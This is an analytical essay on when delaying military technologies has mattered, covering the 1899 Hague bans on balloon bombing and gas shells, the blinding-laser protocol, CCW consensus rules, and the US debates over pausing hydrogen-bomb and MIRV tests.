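# When Delaying a Military Technology Has Changed Its Use or Governance

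## What does delaying a weapon mean, and how can its effect be judged?

Delaying a military technology means postponing the testing, building, fielding or use of a weapon that a state could pursue. Governments have done this by treaty or simply by announcement, sometimes for a few years and sometimes for good. In the Hague Peace Conference's *Declaration (IV,1)* of July 1899, states agreed for five years not to drop explosives from balloons. The CCW Review Conference's *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* of October 1995 banned the use of lasers designed to blind people permanently, and set no end date.

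The legal difference between the balloon and laser bans is smaller than it looks. The laser ban belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose parties add rules on particular weapons over time, and any party may leave on a year's notice. However, a state that is at war when the year runs out must keep to the rules until the war ends, according to the treaty text reprinted in the ICRC's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005). The main difference is that the balloon ban lapsed unless governments renewed it, while the laser ban continues unless a government withdraws.

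### Forms of delay

Moratorium, pre-emptive ban and renunciation are kinds of commitment, while test pause and production deferral describe the stage at which work stops. The labels therefore overlap. For instance, governments often pause tests by moratorium but can also do so by treaty.

| Form | What it is | What it stops | What it usually leaves free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moratorium | A declared pause, by one state or several, that can end without breaking a treaty | The activity named in the declaration | Everything else, including preparations to resume |
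| Pre-emptive ban | A legal prohibition that comes before wide use of the weapon in war | Use, and sometimes transfer or production | Research, and often development |
| Renunciation | One state's declared decision to give up a weapon | That state's own programme | Rivals' programmes, and often defensive research at home |
| Test pause | A halt to trials | Full-scale proof that a new design works | Design work, and production of types already proven |
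| Production deferral | A decision not to build yet | Manufacture and fielding | Research and prototypes |

The Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, points out that the laser protocol does not stop states from developing or stockpiling blinding lasers, and does not require them to disclose what they hold.

The number of pre-emptive bans depends on how strictly one defines "pre-emptive". Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, called the laser protocol the first ban since 1868 on a weapon not yet used in battle. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, count several others, including the bans on biological weapons and on nuclear weapons in space. Japan had used biological weapons in China decades before the 1972 convention banned them, so that ban counts only if "pre-emptive" means before wide use. This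 looser definition is more useful, because armies have often tried a weapon once or twice before anyone banned it.

### The vocabulary of arms control

Lamberth and Scharre define arms control as agreements between states to control weapons at any stage from research to use. By this definition, a state that gives up a weapon on its own is delaying it without practising arms control. Many arms control agreements also don't delay weapons. For example, New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, capped the number of long-range nuclear weapons but let both countries keep building them.

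Verification is how states check that others are keeping an agreement. Inspectors do this under the Chemical Weapons Convention, while the United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own intelligence services for the SALT I agreement on missiles. Drawing on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, Lamberth and Scharre argue that verification is so hard to arrange because an inspection open enough to prove compliance may also show the inspecting side where its rival is weak. States sometimes narrow a ban to avoid this problem. Doswald-Beck reports that four states opposed a ban on producing blinding lasers partly because it would have needed verification.

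Where checks are poor, governments worry about breakout, which means resuming a restrained activity fast enough to gain an advantage before others can respond. A state that has paused its tests but kept its design teams together and its test site ready can resume much faster than one that has closed its factories and lost its specialists.

Reciprocity means keeping a restraint because the other side keeps it, and only for as long as it does. In a study that Lamberth and Scharre rely on, James Morrow examined 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. He concluded that "Unilateral restraint is rare." Treaties differ in whether they still bind their parties when a non-party joins the war. The balloon declaration applied only in wars between its parties and stopped binding all of them once an outsider joined.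 Under the CCW, states that have accepted a protocol must still follow it toward one another even when another country in the war has not accepted it.

Banning a dual-use technology, one with both civilian and military applications, would hurt civilians too, so negotiators usually restrict particular weapons or ways of using them. The European powers that signed arms agreements between 1868 and 1936 restricted certain bullets, gases and ships, and the wartime use of aircraft and submarines, but not chemistry or the combustion engine.

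Customary law is practice that states follow widely and accept as law, and it can bind countries that never signed a treaty on the subject. A temporary restraint can become customary law, and so continue after its expiry date, if enough states hold back for long enough and come to think that they must. This test is demanding, since a state that holds back because it has no use for a weapon has not accepted any obligation. Lamberth and Scharre think that legal form has had little influence on whether restraints hold, and that fear of a response in kind has had far more.

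### How the CCW adopts a rule

The CCW is a general treaty with separate protocols attached. UNODA, the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, lists five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after wars. A country that joins must accept at least two and may choose which, so coverage is uneven. In July 2023 the convention had 126 parties, of which 109 had accepted the protocol on lasers and 97 the one on leftover explosives. A new protocol takes effect six months after the twentieth state consents to it.

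Any party can propose a new protocol. If a majority of the parties agree, and at least eighteen do, the UN Secretary-General calls a conference that all states may attend. Article 8 of the treaty provides that the conference "may agree" on a protocol, but it does not use the word "consensus". The CCW Review Conference's *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) refer back to Article 8 and set no voting rule. Consensus is therefore a practice that the parties have kept to. According to Doswald-Beck, delegations thought before the 1995 conference that a new protocol would probably require consensus, which suggests that they did not regard the matter as settled.

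The consensus practice in effect gives every party a veto. In 2021, twenty countries asked for dedicated discussions on incendiary weapons, and Russia and Cuba blocked even informal consultations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021). Five years later, the parties were discussing autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority had backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia refused the word "negotiate", and the majority made concessions in stages, first accepting "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" instead of a protocol, and then accepting less than that. By half past three in the morning on the final night, the draft had "elaborate"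 in place of "negotiate" and had lost a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) notes that the 128 parties postponed deciding whether the result will be legally binding.

Human Rights Watch would rather negotiate a treaty outside the consensus forum, as governments did to ban landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. No single country can block a treaty made that way, but the largest military powers can ignore it. The United States, Russia and China all stayed out of the landmine ban. A treaty that requires consensus is harder to reach but more likely to include the countries that could build the weapon. Governments adopted the ban on blinding lasers by consensus after the United States dropped its objection.

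### Four questions, four results

To judge any delay, it helps to ask how much time it gained, what people did with that time, what rivals did meanwhile, and what followed.

The time gained by delaying a weapon is the gap between the date it arrived and the date it would have arrived otherwise, and the second date is always an estimate. This gap can differ from the length of the ban. A five-year ban on something that nobody could have built for ten years gains no time. A short interruption can delay a technology for longer than the interruption itself if it disrupts the learning that comes from building. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, describes this effect in civilian nuclear power. Until about 1970, the cost of a plant per kilowatt fell by a constant fraction each time total capacity doubled. Regulation and public opposition then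 cut construction, so engineers learned less about building plants cheaply, and nuclear power stayed uncompetitive in many places.

How people use the time varies more. They can negotiate, work out how to verify a treaty, prepare defences, study how dangerous the weapon is, or waste the time. A restraint that covers research may even prevent people from gathering the evidence that could show it is unnecessary. Korzekwa gives the example of geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Opponents of experiments object that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but the evidence is missing because they have opposed the experiments.

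When a state delays a weapon, its rivals may also stop, carry on as before, or speed up. Their behaviour determines whether the delay put that state at a disadvantage. A rival outside the restraint also shows roughly what a government does without it. The comparison is inexact because rivals react to each other, and one may drop a programme because its opponent did.

As for what followed, there are four results to tell apart:

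- States made a lasting rule.
- The weapon lost its appeal.
- The weapon arrived later but unchanged.
- The activity moved to a substitute or into secret.

Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) surveys technologies that people delayed, dropped or never built, and includes cases that fit the first three. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War era. Risk and cost ended work on the nuclear-powered aircraft. Political and bureaucratic infighting delayed India's nuclear weapons programme, but India still built a bomb. Korzekwa cites the Soviet Union's biological weapons research as a case of secrecy.

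A weapon may be absent because a lasting rule keeps governments from building it or because they no longer want it, and the two cases look the same from outside. If governments would start building the weapon once the rule was removed, the rule was preventing them.

### Why a missing weapon proves little

That question is hard to answer from the historical record, largely because, as Maas explains, people remember dangerous new weapons and failed treaties, while weapons that nobody built appear only in footnotes, if they were recorded at all. By his count, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust". The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, with about 670,000 times the yield of the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built.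 People who don't know about these cases will underestimate how often states hold back.

The second difficulty is telling why a government abandoned a weapon. Maas finds that in some cases officials thought the technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant. In others he attributes the decision to institutional infighting or diplomatic haggling, and in a few to a real concern about risk, treaty commitments or public opinion. Observers who notice an abandoned weapon are therefore only sometimes right in their usual assumption that it would never have worked and that the government would otherwise have raced to build it.

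He concludes that people are too pessimistic about restraint, and he seems right that it happens more often than they think. But that doesn't show that deliberate delay works. When the cause of a delay is unclear, it is as risky to credit a treaty as to dismiss one. The survey also counts delays that nobody chose, such as the five thousand years weavers went without the flying shuttle because nobody had thought of it.

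Korzekwa raises a further doubt about his own cases, which are all civilian. Societies passed up benefits worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more, but he could not establish who would have received them, and so whether anyone able to act was strongly tempted. He calls this the biggest reason to question what the cases show. The equivalent for weapons is military utility, the advantage a state expects from a weapon over the alternatives it already has. Governments lose little by banning something they don't much want. Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons of modest value, and they contrast chemical weapons, which most states have given up, with nuclear weapons, which are far more terrible and still in service. A simple count of bans that held will therefore make bans look more effective than they are, because it will include many weapons that states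 might have left alone anyway.

Better evidence comes from before the decision, such as a funded programme, a working prototype or requests for the weapon from officers. Records of the government's internal debate are better still, although they can stay secret for decades. Portable lasers capable of blinding people were close to manufacture in both China and the United States in 1995, so their absence from later wars would be much stronger evidence that delay had an effect than the absence of Teller's ten-gigaton bomb.

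## Why did the 1899 bans on balloon bombing and gas shells not hold?

At the first Hague Peace Conference, in 1899, governments considered restraints on many weapons and rejected most of them. Russia had called the conference. Hull (1908), in *The Two Hague Conferences and Their Contributions to International Law*, wrote that the idea arose while Russian ministers were looking for a way to avoid paying for new artillery. Russian delegates proposed freezing the design of muskets, field guns and explosives, and giving up submarines. Holls (1900), in *The Peace Conference at the Hague*, observed that Russia was the only great power willing to restrict improvements that made weapons more efficient.

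The conference banned explosives dropped from balloons, shells for spreading gas, and bullets that expand in the body. Only the bullets were in regular service, with British troops in India. In the other two cases, governments gave up weapons they did not yet have.

### The five-year limit

A subcommittee first voted almost unanimously to ban balloon bombing permanently. A week later Captain William Crozier of the United States, who had voted for the permanent ban, asked for a five-year limit instead. He said the balloons of 1899 could not be steered and carried little, so their explosives would fall "like useless hailstones" on soldiers and civilians alike, which was a good reason to ban them for the time being. But he argued that a steerable balloon might one day strike the decisive point of a battle, shorten the fighting and spare everyone elsewhere. Nobody knew whether balloons would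 become that precise, he said, and governments could always extend the ban if they still looked indiscriminate. Russia proposed a ten-year limit but failed to win support, and the conference then unanimously accepted five.

This was a sensible way to handle ignorance, but Crozier assumed that the only change would be that governments knew more when they returned to the question, whereas some of them would also own airships by then.

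Britain did not join the balloon ban, even though its delegates had supported Crozier's argument. Lord Wolseley, the head of the British army, was urging Britain that year to explore bombing from balloons, arguing that better weapons make up for small numbers. The Dutch government's treaty database has no entry for Britain among the parties to the *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*, but it lists France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia as parties from 1900. The ban ended for all of them on 4 September 1905.

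Russia and Japan were at war from February 1904 until the day after the five-year ban on balloon bombing expired. Neither army bombed the other from the air, but the declaration deserves little credit for this because neither had an aircraft capable of it. As far as anyone can tell, the ban did not delay aerial bombing at all.

### Who wanted the ban in 1907

By the time delegates returned to The Hague in the summer of 1907, airships could be steered. Hull, who covered the conference as a journalist, writes that reports reached it of a German airship flying at thirty miles an hour and of the French prime minister spending two hours over Paris in *La Patrie*. France was planning an airship corps for its forts on the German frontier.

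Belgium proposed renewing the balloon ban for another five years. Britain, which now supported the ban, asked to extend it until the close of a third peace conference, which Hull expected to be at least seven years away. The renewal passed by 29 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions, but few of the states with airships voted for it. France opposed it, arguing that the ordinary rules of land warfare were enough. Germany had backed renewal in the subcommittee on condition that everyone agreed, and Hull thinks French opposition probably changed its vote. Japan abstained, saying it saw little use in binding itself toward some powers while others remained free.

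| State | 1899 ban | 1907 vote on renewal | After the vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | Stayed out | For | Signed, ratified 1909 |
| United States | Signed | For | Signed, ratified 1909 |
| Austria-Hungary | Joined | For | Signed, never ratified |
| Italy | Joined | Apparently for | Did not sign |
| Japan | Joined | Abstained | Did not sign |
| France | Joined | Against | Did not sign |
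| Germany | Joined | Against | Did not sign |
| Russia | Joined | Against | Did not sign |

The UK Treaty Series' *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1910) lists the signatures. Italy declined to sign, although it is not on Hull's lists of states that opposed renewal or abstained, and so seems to have voted for the ban. *Peace Conference* (1907), a press report in New Zealand's Papers Past newspaper archive, describes an Italian proposal to permit bombing only from steerable balloons with military crews. The subcommittee approved the proposal by 21 votes to 8, but Italy later withdrew it.

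Arthur Kuhn, an American lawyer writing in 1910, attributed the resistance of France, Germany and Italy to the progress each had made in aviation. Britain changed its position for a similar reason, since its security rested on its navy and aircraft threatened to make the navy less important. In both 1899 and 1907, some of the support for restraint came from states that expected to lose from the new weapon. Such support can still help a treaty pass, but it disappears when a state catches up.

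Britain also gave up little. In August 1909, according to Hansard (1909), the record of debates in Parliament, the government reported a finding that large rigid airships were probably the only aircraft of real value to the navy. Britain could still pursue them after it ratified the renewed ban that November, because the declaration prohibited dropping explosives but left states free to build airships and scout with them. Germany had not signed, so the ban would not have bound Britain in a war against it.

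### Libya and the First World War

On 1 November 1911 an Italian pilot, Giulio Gavotti, dropped small bombs by hand on Ottoman positions in Libya. Italian airships followed. In March 1912 a newspaper reported that a bomb had landed in a street in Zanzour, near Tripoli, killing four civilians and wounding ten. *The Use of Balloons in the War Between Italy and Turkey*, a comment in the *American Journal of International Law*, used that unconfirmed report to work out what the law required. The 1907 declaration bound neither side in this war because Italy had not signed it, although the Ottoman Empire had.

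Aeroplanes did not exist in 1899, but the ban's wording was broad enough to include them. The delegates had also prohibited "other new methods of a similar nature", according to the text published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ban would have applied to Gavotti's aeroplane if Italy had been a party.

A weaker rule did apply. The French delegation had persuaded the 1907 conference to add "by whatever means" to Article 25 of the regulations on land warfare, which forbids bombarding undefended towns. Both Italy and the Ottoman Empire had accepted it. However, it protected only "undefended" places, and a government at war could describe very few enemy cities that way. In defended towns, attackers had to spare hospitals, churches and similar buildings only "as far as possible".

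This was roughly the law in 1914. Since France, Germany and Russia had all stayed out of the renewed declaration, it did not restrict anyone in the First World War. German airships and aeroplanes killed about 1,400 people in Britain, and by the end of the war every major belligerent had bombed enemy cities. They broke other rules in doing so, but not the balloon ban, which had already failed in 1907 when the states with airships refused to sign.

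### Gas shells and gas cylinders

The gas declaration, by contrast, had Germany, France and Russia among its parties. Britain joined in 1907, which left the United States as the only holdout among the powers at the conference. The declaration also had no expiry date, but its wording was inadequate.

Russia first proposed banning new explosives in general. When that failed, its naval delegate, Captain Scheine, suggested banning shells that spread asphyxiating gas. An Austrian delegate objected that every explosive gives off some harmful gas, so Scheine narrowed the proposal to shells made for the purpose of spreading asphyxiating gas. The authentic French text expressed this limit as *but unique*, or "sole object". Without it, the ban might have covered ordinary artillery.

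Captain Alfred Mahan, the American naval delegate, voted against the ban on gas shells at every stage. He argued first that no such shell was in practical use, so delegates could not know whether it would be decisive or needlessly cruel. He added that people had once called firearms and torpedoes treacherous too. He also saw no reason why gassing men was worse than sinking a warship at midnight and leaving four or five hundred sailors to drown. Andrew White, who led the American delegation, was unconvinced, and wrote in his diary that gas could kill women and children in towns, while torpedoes were used only against naval forces.

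Germany evaded the ban on gas shells early in the First World War. In October 1914, German gunners at Neuve-Chapelle fired shrapnel shells with an irritant powder added. The ban covered only projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases, and these shells also scattered shrapnel. On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres opened more than 5,000 steel cylinders and let the wind carry about 150 tonnes of chlorine over the French lines. German officials argued that this was lawful because a cylinder is not a projectile.

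Better drafting probably would not have prevented the gas attack at Ypres. The German army had practical reasons to use cylinders, since it was short of shells and a shell held little gas. The Hague regulations' broader ban on "poison or poisoned weapons" did not stop it either. British troops released chlorine from cylinders at Loos five months later, and by 1916 both sides were firing lethal gas shells, which the declaration plainly covered. Because the declaration covered shells but not cylinders, Germany had an excuse to use gas first, and after that the other armies had little reason to hold back.

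Still, it is hard to draft a rule about a weapon that nobody has built, because the rule has to describe the weapon and the description will follow the designs that people can imagine. In 1899 the delegates pictured gas arriving in a shell, or perhaps from a balloon, and prohibited the shell.

An alternative to banning specific devices is to prohibit an effect, such as needless suffering, whatever device produces it. Almost all states have accepted the principle against unnecessary suffering, but they have never agreed on what it means, so it has rarely decided whether a particular weapon is lawful (Watts, 2015, *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*).

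The ban on expanding bullets suggests that precise descriptions work better once the weapon exists. Britain complained that the proposed ban specified details of the bullet's construction, even whether its metal jacket had cuts in it. Crozier proposed instead to prohibit any bullet that did more damage than necessary to stop a man. Holls reports that the committee kept the technical wording by twenty votes to two. Britain accepted the ban in 1907, and it has lasted. The delegates could examine real bullets, and only one great power particularly wanted to keep them.

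Governments later fixed the gas rule in the same way, after the weapon had come into use. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use in war of poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices", so it covers gas released from cylinders as well as gas fired in shells.

### Did the failed bans help later lawmakers?

There is a good case that the 1899 bans still mattered, because lawmakers usually borrow phrases and analogies from older rules, and a weapon that has become a subject of law tends to remain one. The clearest example is the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which prohibited exploding bullets. When Britain later began making expanding bullets, it could truthfully say that they did not explode. But British ministers found it much harder to deny that they were violating the spirit of the 1868 ban, and other governments used its language against them in 1899.

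An attempt in 1907 to make the balloon ban permanent failed, but it led delegates to add the words "by whatever means" to Article 25, according to the Red Cross note in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*, a page in a Swedish legal database. The attempt therefore produced a permanent rule that also bound states outside the declaration. Governments also seem to have felt some need to explain their air attacks. When France carried out its first large raid on German factories in 1915, it defended the attack by saying that the factories made poison gas.

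After the war, the Washington naval conference of 1922 asked a commission of lawyers whether the existing rules were still adequate. Six countries took part: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands, according to the note in lagen.nu's *Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy in Time of War*. Their 1923 draft prohibited bombing "for the purpose of terrorizing the civil population". No government adopted it as a treaty, but the League of Nations cited it in the 1930s when condemning air raids in Spain and China. In 1963 a Tokyo court treated the draft as customary law in its judgment on the atomic bombings. In 1977 governments finally agreed on detailed rules for air attacks on land targets, in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Much like the 1923 draft, the protocol prohibits violence whose main purpose is to spread terror among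 civilians.

The Second World War is the hardest test of this argument. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany assured President Roosevelt that they would not bomb civilians, but Germany bombed Warsaw heavily that month. Britain avoided targets in German towns until May 1940, but it also had a weak bomber force and feared retaliation, so its restraint is little evidence of the law's effect. Britain and the United States were the only great powers that had ratified the balloon ban of 1907, yet both went on to bomb civilians. In February 1942 the British government directed its bombers to aim at the morale of German civilians, almost exactly what the 1923 draft would have prohibited. American bombers killed perhaps 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in March 1945.

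The rule against gas came from the same conference as the rule against bombing from balloons, and armies had broken it just as thoroughly by 1918. Yet in the Second World War, European armies kept large stocks of gas and did not use them on the battlefield, while restraint on bombing collapsed. Both rules had failed and later lawmakers had improved both, so that history cannot explain the difference. Fear of retaliation explains more. Italy gassed Ethiopians in the 1930s and Japan gassed Chinese troops, and neither opponent could retaliate with gas. Commanders also thought that bombing cities might win the war, and few of them thought that of gas.

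The early air rules probably helped the drafters of the 1977 agreement, mostly by giving them wording and distinctions to work with, but they are much less likely to have brought the agreement about. By then governments had seen what bombing did to Warsaw, Hamburg and Hiroshima, and would have had reason to write such rules even without the 1899 ban. The balloon ban is formally still in force among its few parties because it was to last until the end of the third peace conference, which never met.

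## Would delaying the hydrogen bomb or multiple-warhead missiles have changed anything?

The Hague delegates restrained weapons that few armies could yet use. American officials later considered delaying two weapons that the United States was well placed to build first: the hydrogen bomb, between 1949 and 1952, and, around 1970, the MIRV, a missile whose warheads can each hit a different target. The United States built both without a pause, so any estimate of what a delay would have gained depends on guessing what the Soviet Union would have done.

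In both cases, the best moment for a delay was just before the first full-scale test. That was the last stage at which a state could check from outside whether its rival was holding back, because designers could not trust either weapon without testing it, and foreign instruments could detect the tests. Earlier work was mostly calculation and design, which no outsider could monitor. After the test, the weapon existed and its owner could hide it.

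### The advice of October 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. That bomb worked by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. Some American scientists and politicians wanted to respond by developing a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super", which would use a fission bomb to make light atoms fuse. The US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort to build it.

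The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a concerted programme had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. The bomb would be hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, and designers could make it larger still by adding cheap fuel. All eight members present advised against an all-out effort to build it, but they disagreed about the terms of restraint.

Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to give up the weapon unconditionally. They warned that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and argued that building it would not deter the Soviet Union from building one too. If the Soviet Union used one, they argued, America's stock of atomic bombs could inflict comparable damage in return.

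Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed inviting all nations to pledge not to develop hydrogen bombs. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors because other countries could probably detect a test. American aircraft had picked up fallout from the first Soviet atomic test within a week. Fermi later told a government hearing that he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born" (transcript in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002).

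None of the eight wanted to stop all work on nuclear weapons. The same report called for more tactical atomic weapons and strongly favoured research on "boosting", in which a little fusion fuel makes a fission bomb more efficient. The United States would therefore have kept learning about fusion during a delay.

President Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build it, heard that they could, and replied that "we have no choice". McGeorge Bundy, later President Kennedy's national security adviser, told the story in The New York Review of Books in 1982. Bundy thought Truman was right given his two options, racing or abstaining alone, but objected that nobody had offered him a mutual ban on testing. Secrecy had kept the debate to a handful of people, and Fermi and Rabi, whose idea the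 ban was, did not lobby for it.

### The proposal to postpone the first test

In early 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design for the hydrogen bomb. A fission bomb at one end of a casing would compress and ignite a separate charge of fusion fuel, which could be as large as the designers liked. The United States scheduled a test, code-named Mike, for November 1952.

That spring the State Department appointed a panel on disarmament, chaired by Oppenheimer, with Bundy as secretary. One member was Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American military research in the Second World War. On 6 May Bush suggested telling Moscow that the United States would not test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union did not test one either. The offer would show whether the Soviet government kept its word, and no one would have to inspect Soviet territory to find out. According to the State Department's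 *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), he offered the idea only as an illustration. An official named John Ferguson objected that an agreement without inspection would undercut the United States' insistence on inspection before any disarmament.

The panel turned the idea into a formal recommendation to postpone Mike. It argued that a successful test would prove to Soviet scientists that the bomb was possible and push them to match it. Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, replied that the Soviet Union could use a pause to catch up and then break it. He also doubted that the United States could always detect violations from a distance. Senior officials dismissed the proposal in October, and it never reached Truman. The historian Barton Bernstein, who examined the episode as a possible missed opportunity, concluded that Truman would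 almost certainly have refused.

A postponement would have done the United States little harm in the short run. Mike was an experimental device weighing about 80 tons, and officials expected to need 18 months after a successful test before they could begin stockpiling weapons.

| Date | State | Test | Yield | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | 10 megatons | Two-stage hydrogen device, too heavy to use as a weapon |
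| November 1952 | United States | King | 500 kilotons | Very large fission bomb |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | "Joe 4" | About 400 kilotons | Fission bomb with layers of fusion fuel |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15 megatons | Two-stage bomb that engineers could adapt for aircraft |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | RDS-37 | 1.6 megatons | Two-stage bomb dropped from an aircraft |

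The Soviet Union first tested a design like that of the American Mike test three years after the United States did. People often put the gap at less than a year, counting from Mike to the Soviet test of August 1953. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) rejects this comparison because the 1953 device used a different design that limited its power.

### Was waiting safe?

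Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, worked out what the United States would have risked by following its advisers in 1950 (*The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1975). He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint and tested its layered bomb in August 1953, as it did. American instruments would have identified the fusion reactions at once, and the United States would have started a crash programme.

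York estimated that this later programme would have tested a bomb like Mike between September 1955 and April 1956. It would have had much better computers than the real programme had in 1950, and several more years of research on boosting. In his worst plausible case, the Soviet Union still tested its own two-stage bomb in November 1955. The two tests would then have been within months of each other, a gap that would have mattered little because going from a prototype to a large stock of weapons usually takes years. Meanwhile, the United States would have had far more fission bombs, including the 500-kiloton design.

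York thought it more likely that the Soviet test would have been delayed until 1957 or 1958. In reality, Soviet designers learned from the Mike test that a much more powerful design existed, and the test's fallout might have given them clues to how it worked. Later research makes it less likely that the fallout helped, since Soviet scientists apparently lacked the equipment to analyse it well enough.

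The military argument is still convincing without the fallout, because York's worst case does not depend on it and still left the United States safe. But as Bundy pointed out, a president who abstained alone would have suffered severe political damage when the Soviet Union appeared to pull ahead. A mutual ban would have reduced that problem, because a Soviet test would have been a clear violation.

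### Would Moscow have stopped?

The Soviet programme was well under way before Truman's decision. The Soviet weapons physicist German Goncharov, in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (1996), dates its official start to 10 June 1948, when the Council of Ministers ordered research on a hydrogen bomb. Three months earlier Klaus Fuchs, a physicist spying for Moscow, had handed over a detailed description of American work on the Super. Soviet leaders took this as evidence of American progress and demanded a response.

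Given this history, a unilateral American renunciation looks unpromising. Stalin's government knew about the American research and would have had little reason to believe that it had stopped. Andrei Sakharov, who devised the layered bomb and later became a dissident, wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint "either as a clever feint, or as the manifestation of stupidity", and would have pressed on to exploit it in both cases. EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov* reproduces the passage.

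Sakharov was in a good position to judge, but he was writing about the United States giving up the weapon unilaterally. Fermi, Rabi and Bush had proposed that each side hold back only while the other did. No American ever put that offer to Moscow, and neither Sakharov's remark nor the starting date of the Soviet programme shows how Stalin would have answered. He would probably have refused, since he had rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy. However, that plan required intrusive inspection, and a test ban would not have.

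Soviet physicists were also capable of finding the two-stage principle themselves. In January 1949 Sakharov described using an extra plutonium charge to compress his layered bomb. Goncharov calls this the basic idea of the two-stage design. But Sakharov didn't return to it for five years, by which time the United States had exploded Mike. That timing fits York's guess that the American test sped up Soviet work, though Soviet designers may instead have turned to the two-stage design because they had exhausted the simpler approach.

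The best case for postponing Mike is that both countries were about to change leaders. Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, and Stalin died that March. York thought that Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev, who emerged as the Soviet leader over the next few years, were more interested in arms control than their predecessors, but he still put their chance of stopping the hydrogen bomb well below 50 percent. A six-month pause would have let the new leaders consider a ban before either country had a two-stage bomb. By then, however, Soviet scientists were close to testing their layered bomb. A ban on all fusion explosions would have required them to abandon it, while a ban on only multimegaton explosions would have let them test it and keep improving their designs.

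A delay could also have had a downside, because without the tests political leaders might have taken longer to understand that their rivals, too, considered nuclear war unacceptable. David Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* describes how the tests frightened them. Winston Churchill read an account of the Mike test and wrote to Eisenhower that four or five such bombs could obliterate several million people in London. Three days later, the Soviet premier Georgy Malenkov warned publicly that a new world war would mean "the end of world civilization". Holloway argues that by the mid-1950s the leaders of the nuclear powers all knew that the others also considered nuclear war unacceptable.

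Postponing the Mike test would have been reasonable, though unlikely to succeed. It offered a small chance of a ban and a better chance of a few years' delay, with little military disadvantage. By 1955 both the United States and the Soviet Union had tested two-stage bombs, and later agreements could only limit further testing.

### Multiple warheads

The United States had a similar opportunity with MIRVs, missiles whose warheads can each be aimed at a different target. The warheads ride on a small manoeuvring stage that changes course between releases. Engineers need repeated test flights to make this accurate, and a rival can watch the warheads separate on radar. Once the missile is in its silo, satellite photographs can show the silo but not the number of warheads under the nose cone. A ban on flight tests would therefore have been much easier to check than a ban on deployment.

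Inspectors can count warheads if governments let them in. Later American and Soviet missile treaties combined on-site inspections with radar tracking of test flights (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). In 1970, however, Moscow was unwilling to accept inspectors, so flight testing was the last stage at which limits on multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) could be verified with the methods then available.

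The United States first flew its two MIRV missiles, Minuteman III and Poseidon, on 16 August 1968. Senator Edward Brooke began campaigning for a halt to the tests in 1969. On 9 April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a broader resolution urging President Nixon to propose to the Soviet Union that both countries immediately suspend deployment of all offensive and defensive strategic weapons. The resolution was not binding, and the first Minuteman III missiles entered service that June.

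The two governments discussed a MIRV ban at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) that spring, but each made an offer that suited its own position. Washington proposed to ban testing and deployment and demanded on-site inspections. This would have frozen a Soviet programme that had not yet flown a MIRV, while the United States kept what it had learned from twenty months of flights. Moscow proposed to ban production and deployment but allow testing, which would have let it catch up and left Washington unable to check whether Soviet factories were making the warheads. A test ban would have been easier to agree before August 1968, because neither side yet had a lead to protect.

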